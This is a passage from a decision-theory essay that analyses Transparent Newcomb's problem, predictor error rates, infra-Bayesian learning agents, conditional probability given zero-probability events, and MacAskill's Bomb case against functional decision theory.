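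In the first and last cases, a policy is compatible exactly when no small shift of probability towards any action would raise the prior expected utility. The best policy must meet this condition, but others can meet it too. In one example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must choose twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Given how Theodora's choices depend on hers, Dorothea has three compatible policies: never cooperating, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. Of all the policies available to her, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is the best and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is the worst. A CDT agent with these beliefs can therefore follow the best policy, but may follow a worse one instead.

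Transparent Newcomb doesn't have this problem. Cooper and colleagues extend their result to agents with several possible observations by considering each response separately while holding the others fixed. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes on full, and q the probability that it two-boxes on empty. If the predictor runs one accurate simulation with a full box, the prior expected utility is

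p × [p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000] + (1 − p) × q × $1,000

Its slope with respect to p is $1,001,000 − $2,000p − $1,000q, which is never below $998,000. Shifting towards one-boxing when the box is full is therefore always an improvement, so only policies with p = 1 are compatible. Once p is 1, q makes no difference. A CDT agent with these beliefs must one-box when the box is full and may one-box or two-box when it is empty, just as updateless EDT recommends with a perfect predictor.

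Under the simulation view, an agent that would one-box on seeing a full box but sees an empty one can't explain this by supposing that it is the predictor's model, because the predictor shows its model only a full box. If the predictor is perfect, the real box is full too, so no one with this policy sees an empty one. The beliefs that Cooper and colleagues construct don't help, because they give zero probability to any position that has zero probability under the agent's policy.

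They also prove that no reasonable beliefs would work in every problem. If a dependence can jump, there is a problem whose only best prior policy is incompatible with CDT under any beliefs that meet two conditions. The agent must take seriously the possibility of being an exact copy that might exist, and it must not believe it is somewhere that has zero probability. A predictor that filled the box only for agents *certain* to one-box would create such a jump, because the slightest chance of two-boxing would empty the box. The positive results also require that agents who randomise do so independently on each occasion.

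These theorems are about CDT. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) presents a different difficulty for an EDT agent with beliefs about where it might be. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, and on the second waking she does not remember the first. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3. Conitzer describes a variant in which an EDT agent, whether it is a halfer or a thirder, accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

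The argument requires the agent's choice to be evidence about what it would do when it has different but symmetric information. The calculation that favours one-boxing in the version of Transparent Newcomb considered here doesn't rely on such evidence, because the model and the real agent both see a full box and have the same information. The calculation would rely on such evidence if the predictor showed its model a mirror image of the room.

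## The case for requiring that the predictor can err

On the simulation view, EDT can assign a value to two-boxing in front of a full box because this could happen inside the predictor's model. A simpler remedy is to consider only predictors whose error rate is above zero, however small. Real predictors make mistakes, and it isn't obvious that a theory of choice needs to cover perfect ones.

### Reasons to set the perfect case aside

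Neal wants to settle Newcomb's problem by describing versions of it that could actually happen. In these versions the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, so it relies on statistical patterns in who takes one box and who takes two. Such a predictor will be far from perfect, but with the usual payoffs and an opaque box, EDT and CDT disagree whenever it is right more than 50.05% of the time.

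A record of successes also could not show that a predictor's error rate is exactly zero, although a longer record would make a high error rate less plausible. For example, a predictor that errs once in 10,000 cases has an even chance of getting 6,931 forecasts in a row right.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) makes the related argument that anyone who knows the agent's decision perfectly cannot use the laws of probability to work out what would have followed from a different decision. Most of the paper therefore assumes imperfect knowledge. The best choice then depends strongly on how much more the agent thinks the predictor knows than she does about how she decides.

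None of this shows that the perfect case is contradictory. If predictions depend on the agent's decision rule, as MacDermott and colleagues propose, an error rate of zero is as consistent as one of 1%. Allowing errors doesn't necessarily make the case realistic either, since Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, considers even a 90% accurate predictor science fiction. A better reason for requiring that the predictor can err would be that this settles what the agent should do, or that agents could not learn to deal with a predictor that cannot err.

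### Shrinking the error rate

Let e be the error rate, and suppose the agent takes both boxes if it sees an empty one. Its policy then does better if it one-boxes on seeing a full box than if it two-boxes, by

(1 − 2e) × $1,000,000 − (1 − e) × $1,000

The first term is the gain from finding the million more often, and the second is the cost of leaving the thousand behind whenever the box is full.

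| Error rate | Advantage of a policy of one-boxing if full | Advantage of two-boxing for an EDT agent that sees the million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$500 | $1,000 |
| 49% | $19,490 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $799,100 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $979,010 | $1,000 |
| One in a million | $998,998 | $1,000 |
| 0 | $999,000 | Undefined |

The policy of one-boxing keeps its advantage up to the threshold of 999/1,999, or about 0.49975, and nothing special happens at zero.

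An evidentialist could fill the gap in the last column by taking the limit as the error rate goes to zero, and an EDT agent would then take both boxes in the perfect case too. So both calculations extend naturally to that case, and they disagree there just as they do at an error rate of 1%. Requiring some error makes both calculations defined, but it doesn't determine which one the agent should follow.

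A low error rate does make the EDT agent's advantage rarer. If the predictor errs once in a million cases, an agent that would take both boxes sees the $1,000,000 only that often, so the extra $1,000 is worth a tenth of a cent on average. But this rarity won't persuade an evidentialist who thinks the agent should act on what it now sees.

The limit also depends on what kind of error we allow. Suppose the predictor is perfect, but the agent misreads what is in the large box one time in a million. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes when it seems to see $1,000,000, the large box is always empty, so the agent can seem to see the money only by misreading. EDT then values two-boxing at $1,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes. This holds however rare the misreadings are, so the limit as their rate goes to zero is one-boxing.

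If both kinds of error are possible but rare, an EDT agent takes both boxes only when misreadings are about a thousand times rarer than mispredictions. So if someone tries to fix the perfect case by adding a little error, their choice of which error to add can determine what EDT recommends.

### Perfect and nearly perfect predictors

Leong objected to this kind of repair because an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently. But *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference in Newcomb's problem, and that this thought reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. People tend to give too much weight to the step from near certainty to certainty, which psychologists call the certainty effect. For an agent that compares policies in Transparent Newcomb, cutting the predictor's error rate from one in a million to zero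 is worth about $2.

Leong's objection is more convincing when the errors are not evenly spread. Someone might two-box 99 times in 100 and one-box only on a whim. A good judge of character would always predict two-boxing and be right 99% of the time. But whenever this person one-boxed, the large box would be empty. A perfect predictor would foresee the whim and put in the million. This person has a good reason to treat the two predictors differently, even though the fallible one is very accurate.

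Neal sets two conditions that exclude such cases from the standard problem. The predictor must be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both, and nothing a participant knows, including facts about their own character, may change the probability that the prediction is right given their choice. Under these conditions, an agent seems to have no reason to care whether the predictor errs once in a million times or never.

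The direction of the errors also matters in the transparent problem. In Leong's version of the hitchhiker with a random number, the driver sometimes rescues people who won't pay but never abandons people who will. A predictor that errs in the same way always fills the large box for an agent that would one-box on seeing it full, and fills it with probability ε for an agent that would two-box. One-boxing on full is then worth $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000 if the agent also takes both boxes when the large one is empty. One-boxing on full is better as long as ε is below 0.999, whereas the threshold is about 0.49975 when errors go both ways.

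### Beliefs as sets of distributions

A different argument for requiring error comes from *infra-Bayesianism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning and decision. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about its environment, and the usual guarantees that it will learn require one of those hypotheses to be true. This requirement is hard to meet when the environment contains the agent itself and others who predict it, because a complete description of that environment would be more complicated than anything the agent could store.

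An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold a set of probability distributions without judging how likely each is to be correct. It calculates each policy's expected result under every distribution in the set and chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, *Knightian uncertainty*.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems. In one of their tests, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every round, so the agent can't learn anything from past rounds. A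 Bayesian agent needs a prior, and with some priors it would pick the first machine. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and picks the second machine.

This caution hurts the infra-Bayesian agent when risks are rare. In another test, the machine that paid out more often also carried a risk of losing 1,000 in some worlds. When nearly all worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety fell short of the best possible result by a median of about 610, and the infra-Bayesian agent by about 10. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by about 40, and a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior by only 0.4.

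Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent the original Newcomb problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy with those payoffs. The test is limited because the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is harder for infra-Bayesian agents.

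### Pseudocausality

A decision problem is *pseudocausal* if what happens to an agent cannot depend on how it would respond to situations that its policy gives zero probability. To test for this, we compare two policies. If everything that could happen to an agent with the first policy is also consistent with the second, both policies must lead to the same results.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fails the test. An agent that always two-boxes sees an empty box and takes both. A conformist, who one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty, would also take both in that situation, so everything the always-two-boxing agent does is consistent with the conformist policy. Yet the conformist wins $1,000,000 and the other agent wins $1,000. They differ only in their response to a full box, which the always-two-boxing agent has no chance of seeing.

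Now suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time. The always-two-boxing agent sometimes finds a full box and takes both, which a conformist would never do. Some of its possible experiences are now inconsistent with the conformist policy, so the two policies may lead to different results without violating the condition. The same is true if the error rate is one in a billion.

Errors help only if the predictor occasionally fills the box for agents that would two-box. If its only mistake were to leave the box empty for some agents that would one-box, an agent that always two-boxes would still never see a full box, and the problem would still fail the test.

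### Newcomb's problem judged by the worst case

In the infra-Bayesian model of these problems, an agent plays the same game over many episodes. At the start of each episode, it does not know which policy the predictor has attributed to it, and it assigns no probabilities to the possibilities. If the agent acts as the attributed policy would, the episode continues as the problem describes. If it acts differently, it contradicts the hypothesis that the predictor correctly foresaw its policy, and that history stops.

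When a history stops, its probability drops out of the calculation, so the remaining probabilities can add up to less than 1. The agent measures results as losses, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and a history that stops adds no loss. The worst case is therefore a history that the agent's own behaviour does not contradict, unless every history has a loss of zero.

In the original problem, with an opaque box and a perfect predictor, winning the million counts as a loss of 0 and winning the thousand as a loss of 1. If the agent one-boxes, either the predictor foresaw it and the loss is 0, or the predictor expected two-boxing and the history stops, so the worst case is 0. If the agent two-boxes, the history continues only if the predictor foresaw it, so the worst case is 1. An agent that minimizes its worst-case loss therefore one-boxes.

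The same method gives a bad result in the perfect transparent case. The table shows what the agent wins with each policy, depending on which policy the predictor attributed to it. A dash marks a history that stops.

| Agent's policy | Attributed: always one-box | Attributed: conformist | Attributed: always two-box | Attributed: rebel | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | – | $0 | $0 |
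| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
| Always two-box | – | – | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
| Rebel | – | – | – | $0 | $0 |

With a loss of 0.999 for winning $1,000 and 1 for winning nothing, the conformist policy and the policy of always two-boxing tie at 0.999. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, although the conformist policy actually wins $1 million and always two-boxing wins $1,000. A conformist cannot rule out that the predictor mistook it for an agent that always two-boxes and so left the box empty. When it sees the empty box, it takes both boxes, as such an agent would, so its behavior never contradicts the mistake. Under either policy, the agent learns to expect an empty box.

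A perfect predictor doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if the agent would two-box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is now the rebel's, which one-boxes on empty, two-boxes on full, and wins $1,001,000. The box can be empty only if the predictor has predicted that the agent would two-box on empty, and a rebel would contradict that prediction by taking one box. The rebel's worst case is therefore also $1,001,000, so the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the best policy.

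This version is not strictly pseudocausal, but it satisfies a weaker condition that is enough for the model to work. The condition requires a best policy that is consistent with everything that could happen under another policy only if that other policy is also one of the best. The version with Drescher's rule and a perfect predictor fails this condition too. Its two best policies are the conformist's and always one-boxing. What happens to an agent that always two-boxes is consistent with the first, and what happens to a rebel is consistent with the second, but neither of those agents follows a best policy.

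In the model's noisy version, the predictor fills the box with probability ε even if the agent would two-box on seeing it full. Over a single episode, the conformist and the agent that always two-boxes still tie, with a worst-case loss of (1 − ε) × 0.999, or 0.989 if ε is 0.01. Over two episodes, the conformist's worst-case average loss falls to 0.979, while the two-boxer's stays at 0.989.

The conformist does better because noise sometimes fills the box by accident. The conformist then contradicts the false attribution by taking only one box, which an agent that always two-boxes would not do. The hypothesis that the predictor makes this mistake in every episode keeps 37% of its weight after 100 episodes and about 0.004% after 1,000. With enough episodes, the conformist policy is the best in the model, and its average loss approaches the loss for winning the million every time. The agent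 that always two-boxes never contradicts the hypothesis, so its loss doesn't improve.

A theorem covers all these cases. If a problem satisfies the weaker condition, then as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss achievable in the problem. Policies that are optimal in the model in that limit are also optimal in the problem.

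Adding the same amount to every loss can change which choice the method favours, because a history that stops still counts as zero. This is hard to justify, since the same addition would not change an ordinary expected-utility maximiser's choice. If we add 1 to every loss in the noisy version with ε = 0.01, the tie in a single episode disappears, and the conformist's loss of 1.979 is lower than the other agent's 1.989. In the perfect case, the tie remains whatever amount we add, so the difference between the two versions isn't just a result of where zero is set on the loss scale.

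### Whether a learning agent should succeed in the perfect case

Kosoy is inclined to think that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in problems that are not pseudocausal. Her standard is whether an agent can learn to do well when it faces a problem repeatedly. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards, can learn to one-box in the original Newcomb problem but fails in other, similar problems. Infra-Bayesian agents can provably learn the best policy in problems of this kind that are pseudocausal. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* adds general limits on how much these agents lose while learning, although the limits are slightly looser than those known for ordinary learners.

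In the perfect transparent case, an updateless agent must keep to its policy even after seeing something that, by its own assumptions, could never happen. Kosoy calls this being "too updateless" and argues that a learning agent can't work this way. If an observation is impossible according to a hypothesis, the agent has to discard the hypothesis and act on the others it has. Otherwise, it could never correct a mistaken belief that something was impossible.

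Kosoy therefore wants to make pseudocausality a condition for a fair decision problem, much as Yudkowsky and Soares already exclude problems that reward agents for choosing the alphabetically first action. Before a problem that fails this condition begins, her agents may wish that they followed a different policy. She accepts this because she considers learning more important.

A critic replied that a learning agent should solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy suspects that this is provably impossible, but she hasn't produced a proof.

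Her argument applies most directly to an agent that expects to take both boxes and then sees a million. What it sees contradicts its beliefs about the predictor and itself, so it has to give up one of those beliefs. An agent that one-boxes on seeing a full box doesn't face this conflict, because it expects a full box. Its difficulty comes earlier, when it is choosing a policy. As long as it would take both boxes on seeing a full one, it sees only empty boxes and gets no experience of what follows a full one.

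The learner could still try each of the four policies for a while and notice that two of them bring the million. Kosoy grants that blind trial and error over policies is easy to program, but she thinks the aim is to exploit regularities in the world. That is a reasonable aim for a theory of learning, but it means that the case with a perfect predictor is hard only for learners that work this way. It doesn't show that no agent could learn to one-box there.

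Kosoy also corrected her claim after her spouse pointed out that it misdescribed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a variant in which the agent's hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations running in it, not only what the agent observes and does. A physicalist agent would one-box in a simple repeated version of the perfect transparent problem, so pseudocausality is not quite the right fairness condition for this variant.

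The physicalist agent still departs from updateless decision theory in more complicated problems. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent might two-box, because it regards the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable.

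In another example, the agent sees a red or green light before pressing a button, but the light is always red. The predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. An updateless agent two-boxes after red, but its policy is to one-box after green, though it will never see green. A physicalist agent that remembered seeing green would decide that it needed to revise all its assumptions about the world, and might take both boxes.

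## What to believe and do on seeing what the policy ruled out

Suppose an agent has settled on one-boxing if it sees the large box full. It is certain that the predictor is perfect and follows Drescher's rule, filling the large box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. It therefore expects to find the million, but when it looks, the large box is empty.

At least one of the agent's beliefs must be false. The agent has to work out which, and still has to decide whether to take the visible $1,000.

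### Who made the mistake?

If the agent has read the box correctly and understands the rule, then either it would have one-boxed on seeing a full box and the predictor got this wrong, or it would have taken both boxes, as the predictor expected, and never had the policy it thought it had.

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, favours the second explanation. In its version, the predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games, so everyone who saw a full box left the thousand. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant. The entry suggests they were probably wrong about what they would have done, given how accurate the predictor is in the cases anyone can test.

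This is plausible for people, who may misjudge how they would behave with a million dollars in front of them. But the predictor's record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only full boxes. Suppose 1,000 people play and 600 of them would one-box on seeing a full box. A cautious predictor fills the box only for the 300 it is surest of, and all 300 one-box. Its record is flawless, even though 300 of the 700 people with empty boxes would also have one-boxed on seeing a full box.

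An agent that allows for both kinds of mistake can weigh them against each other. Suppose it thinks the predictor errs once in a million times, and gives itself a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong about its own policy. If it then sees an empty box, the probability that the predictor erred is

(0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

so the agent should be 99.9% confident that it misjudged itself. If we swap the two figures, it should be 99.9% confident that the predictor erred. What matters is how large one doubt is compared with the other. Making both a billion times smaller hardly changes the answer, but if both are exactly zero the formula returns 0/0.

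Neither explanation gives the agent a new reason to leave the $1,000, since the large box is empty either way. A third explanation, that the agent is the predictor's model, might give it one. The agent would then have to be wrong about the rule too, because Drescher's predictor only shows its model a full box. Suppose the predictor instead tests how the agent responds to an empty box. Leaving the $1,000 then gets the real agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 if the agent is the model, and loses $1,000 if the agent is real. An agent that cares about the real agent's winnings should therefore leave the $1,000 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is such a model.

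### Belief after an event of probability zero

The agent could also draw no conclusion from seeing an empty box. If it gave that observation a probability of zero, the ratio formula doesn't define any probabilities conditional on it. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, thinks it is usually right to stop there, because probabilities conditional on such events are mostly more trouble than they are worth. That is reasonable advice for a mathematician who can avoid conditioning on these events, but it is less helpful to an agent that has just observed one. As Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities*, updating requires a probability for every proposition given every piece of evidence the agent might receive.

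The alternative is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that we had the concept of one thing being likely given another long before anyone wrote down the ratio formula. On this view, the formula constrains conditional probabilities when the condition has positive probability, but it doesn't define them. Conditional probability is the basic notion, and we define unconditional probability from it.

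Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti both developed this approach in the 1930s. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives three axioms, which he credits essentially to Alfréd Rényi:

1. P(U | U) = 1.
2. If V and W cannot both happen, P(V or W | U) = P(V | U) + P(W | U).
3. If V is a special case of X, and X is a special case of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

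The third axiom replaces the ratio formula. Let U cover every possibility, so that P(V | U) and P(X | U) are the ordinary probabilities of V and X. If X has positive probability, dividing by it gives the usual ratio. If X has probability zero, both sides of the axiom are zero whatever value P(V | X) takes, so the axiom doesn't restrict that value.

An agent with primitive conditional probabilities can therefore have beliefs about an empty box it was certain it would never see. But the axioms barely constrain those beliefs. Given an empty box and Drescher's rule, they require the probability that the predictor erred and the probability that the agent misjudged itself to add up to 1, but they allow any split between the two.

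Pruss (2015) makes a more general point in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*. We can combine one agent's probabilities conditional on events of positive probability with another agent's probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, and the result still satisfies the axioms. So two agents could agree on every ordinary probability and still disagree completely about what an empty box means, with one certain that the predictor erred and the other certain that its own policy was never what it thought.

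Common sense doesn't reliably fill the gap, even in a case Myrvold discusses where it appears to. Someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, with every part of the range equally likely. If we then learn only that it was either 1/4 or 3/4, how likely is 1/4? The obvious answer is 1/2, which we get by imagining equally small intervals around the two numbers and letting them shrink. But we could also describe the same event using the number's square root, which would be either 0.5 or about 0.866. Square roots close to 0.866 are about 1.73 times as likely as square roots equally close to 0.5, so shrinking equal intervals around the square roots gives an answer of about 0.37. The original description doesn't specify which intervals to shrink. Similarly, the description of a perfect predictor doesn't specify whether the agent should treat its doubts about the predictor as larger or smaller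 than its doubts about itself.

Halpern describes a more orderly way to hold such beliefs, which the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed. The agent keeps a ranked list of hypotheses, each with its own probabilities. It relies on the first until it observes something that hypothesis gave zero probability, then moves to the next one that allows the observation. Our agent's first hypothesis is that the predictor is perfect and that the agent would one-box on seeing a full box. If its second hypothesis is that the predictor is perfect but the agent would have taken both boxes, it will conclude from an empty box that it misjudged itself. If its second hypothesis is that the predictor can err, it will conclude that the predictor made a mistake.

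This is close to what Kosoy asks of a learning agent, which should drop a refuted hypothesis and act on the others it has. The agent still needs a basis for the ranking. A sensible agent would presumably rank first whichever explanation it would have found more likely had it been a little less certain of everything, but that is a further judgement that the axioms don't require.

### What this does for EDT

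With primitive conditional probabilities, EDT can recommend an action even when the predictor is perfect. It previously could not, because seeing a full box and taking both has probability zero. By the first axiom, conditional on the large box being full and the agent taking both, it is certain that the box is full and the agent takes both. Taking both therefore pays $1,001,000, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes, as it would with any positive error rate.

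This works only if the combination is possible in some sense, because the axioms don't allow conditioning on a contradiction. If the agent believes with probability 1 that the predictor is perfect, there is still a possible world where the predictor errs, and the agent can ask what it would win there. If the possible worlds are defined to include only those where the predictor is perfect, no such world exists and the expected utility remains undefined. The agent must also condition on the box *being* full. If it conditions only on seeming to see a million dollars, it could explain this as a misreading, and the axioms don't determine how much it should expect to win.

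An EDT agent that sees an empty box can two-box without first working out why the box is empty, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whoever made the mistake.

### Choosing between policies that tie

An updateless EDT agent doesn't need beliefs about why the box is empty, since it compares policies using its prior. But in the perfect case, always one-boxing and the conformist policy tie at $1,000,000, so the agent may either take the thousand or leave it when it sees an empty box. It seems odd for a theory of rational choice to allow an agent to turn down free money.

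Game theorists have dealt with a similar problem. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only their own. Suppose a shop threatens to sell at a loss if a rival opens nearby, and the rival stays away. This can be a Nash equilibrium, because the rival avoids a price war and the shop never has to carry out its threat. But if the rival did open, the shop would do better to share the market. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains that such equilibria rest on "incredible threats", and that the search for stricter definitions began with them.

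Reinhard Selten's solution was to suppose that players sometimes make mistakes. His *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* introduced a new concept of perfect equilibrium for games with parts that the players never reach. Econlib explains the idea in terms of a trembling hand. Each player thinks there is a small probability that someone will slip, and the equilibrium must still hold. Every part of the game then has some chance of being reached, so a bad plan for any part lowers a player's expected payoff.

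We can do the same with the predictor. If it errs with any positive probability e, an agent that one-boxes on seeing a full box gains e × $1,000 on average by planning to take the thousand when the box is empty. With an error rate of one in a million, this is a tenth of a cent. The gain is positive however small e becomes, so the conformist policy remains better as e approaches zero. Planning to take the thousand is also better if the predictor is perfect but the agent's hand might slip in front of a full box, because the predictor leaves the box empty whenever a slip is coming.

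Another kind of mistake breaks the tie in favor of always one-boxing. Suppose the agent occasionally misreads a full box as empty, and the predictor accounts for these misreadings when it forecasts what the agent would do in front of a full box. A conformist that would misread the full box would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the conformist wins only $1,000. An agent that always one-boxes would still get the million. Each such misreading costs the conformist $999,000, while each error by the predictor gains it only $1,000. Planning to take the thousand on seeing an empty box is therefore better only if the predictor's errors are more than 999 times as common as the misreadings.

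Updateless agents will object to a further consequence of Selten's method. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require players to be *sequentially rational*: every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. Players must also have beliefs about how the game reached each point, including points they never expected to reach. Bonanno, in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, gives the procedure for checking these beliefs. We replace the strategies with ones that give every choice positive probability and work out the resulting beliefs by Bayes' rule. As these strategies approach the originals, the resulting beliefs must converge to the players' beliefs.

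Sequential rationality requires the agent to take the $1,000 whether the other box is empty or full, because taking both boxes wins more money from that point on. A predictor that foresees this leaves the other box empty, and the agent wins $1,000. An updateless agent can use small mistakes to compare whole policies, but it can't also accept sequential rationality without giving up the million.

The two explanations of an empty box also have counterparts in game theory. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) examines how beliefs based on rare slips relate to beliefs that the players were following some other strategy all along. An agent that concludes the predictor made an error is assuming a slip, while one that concludes it never had the policy it thought it had is assuming a different strategy.

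### When the response to an empty box brings the million

In the perfect case, an agent that one-boxes on seeing a full box can ignore its response to an empty one only because the predictor follows Drescher's rule. That response matters a great deal under the rule that favours the rebel, where the predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it *empty*.

| Policy | Perfect predictor | 1% error rate |
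|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty (conformist) | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty (rebel) | $1,001,000 | $990,990 |

The rebel would leave the thousand behind if it saw an empty box, so the predictor fills the box, and the rebel then takes everything. With a perfect predictor, the rebel never sees an empty box and so never has to leave the thousand behind. But if it planned to take the thousand on seeing an empty box, the predictor would leave the box empty.

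With a 1% error rate, the rebel sometimes sees an empty box. It then leaves the thousand and gets nothing. This costs it $10 on average, but being prepared to do it raises its expected winnings by about $980,000.

The predictor could also require one-boxing in both cases. Always one-boxing is then the only policy that wins the million with a perfect predictor. The table shows how the best policy depends on the rule.

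| The predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it | Best policy in the perfect case | Value | Response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Always one-box, or conformist | $1,000,000 | Either |
| Empty | Rebel | $1,001,000 | Leave the thousand |
| Full, and also on seeing it empty | Always one-box | $1,000,000 | Leave the thousand |

People who discuss the transparent problem often disagree about the empty box because they have different rules in mind. Some people say that an updateless agent should leave the thousand there, since agents that would do so find the box full. This is correct under the second and third rules. Under Drescher's rule it is a mistake, because leaving the thousand gains the agent nothing and, if there is any chance of a predictor error, lowers its expected winnings. The description "you see an empty box, and the predictor is very accurate"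 isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because it doesn't specify the rule.

The predictor's rule also affects what an agent can learn about itself. Under Drescher's rule, an agent that sees an empty box may never find out whether the predictor erred. If the predictor instead tests the response to an empty box, the agent's next move shows whether the prediction was right. Leaving the thousand means the predictor was wrong, while taking it means the predictor was right and the agent never had the policy of leaving it.

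### A bomb in the box

Sticking to a policy can mean losing far more than $1,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to forecast its choice. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she left that box empty. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She also left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left.

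The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. According to MacAskill, FDT tells it to take Left.

The calculation compares two policies for what to do on seeing the bomb. An agent that would take Right nearly always finds a bomb and pays $100. An agent that would take Left nearly always finds no bomb and pays nothing, but once in 10²⁴ times it finds a bomb and burns to death. If the agent values avoiding that death at $10 million, the expected loss from taking Left is $10⁻¹⁷. Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values avoiding the death at more than $10²⁶. An updateless EDT agent with the same assumptions would therefore also take Left.

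A commenter on the essay points out that MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. This omission matters to the calculation. The table compares two policies, and under both, the agent takes Left when there is no bomb.

| Response to a bomb in Left | If the simulation sees no bomb | If the simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Burns once in 10²⁴ times | Burns once in 10²⁴ times |
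| Take Right | Pays $100 once in 10²⁴ times | Pays $100 nearly every time |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left regardless of what the agent would do on seeing one. A real agent that sees a bomb must then be facing the predictor's rare mistake, and the best policy is to pay the $100. This case is like the empty box under Drescher's rule. The updateless agent has a reason to take Left only if the simulated agent sees a bomb, which makes Bomb like the version where the predictor tests the response to an empty box.

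The note makes this second reading more natural. The predictor can't truthfully report her forecast until she has made it, so if her simulation includes a note about the forecast, she has to invent the note. She is then testing how the agent would respond to a situation that may never arise. The note also gives the agent more policies to compare. The agent might find no note, a note reporting a forecast of Left, or a note reporting a forecast of Right. With two possible choices in each case, there are eight policies, and the description of Bomb doesn't specify how the predictor treats all of them.

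If an agent intends to take Left and then sees the bomb, almost any other explanation is more likely than a predictor error, which has a chance of one in a trillion trillion. If the agent had even a one-in-a-billion doubt that it would take Left, the odds are now about a million billion to one that it won't. It may also suspect that someone has misinformed it about the predictor, but that isn't a reason to take Left. If the agent values avoiding death at $10 million, Left is worth the risk at that point only if the chance that the bomb is live is below one in 100,000.

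### Judging the act

MacAskill's objection to taking Left rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent knows which state the world is in and what each action will bring, it should choose the action with the highest utility. It doesn't need to calculate expected utility, because it has no uncertainty. The agent in Bomb knows that Left means burning and Right means losing $100. MacAskill concludes that the advice to take Left is worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends. Both recommend Right here.

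MacAskill gives two replies to the objection that the agent can't be certain because a careful reasoner never gives an empirical claim a probability of 1. He says that anything an agent has as evidence gets probability 1, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty anyway. The second reply is stronger, because Left remains a terrible choice even if there is a 1% chance that the bomb is a dud.

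Schwarz gives the same reason for paying a blackmailer. An agent that can escape ruin for $1 might not have faced blackmail if it were the kind that refuses, but it is facing blackmail now and can no longer avoid that. He adds that another way to build agents that refuse is to make them proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. Refusing then maximises their utility even under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. This works for blackmail but has a drawback in Bomb, where an agent would have to prefer burning to death over paying $100. An agent with that preference is no longer making a sacrifice when it takes Left.

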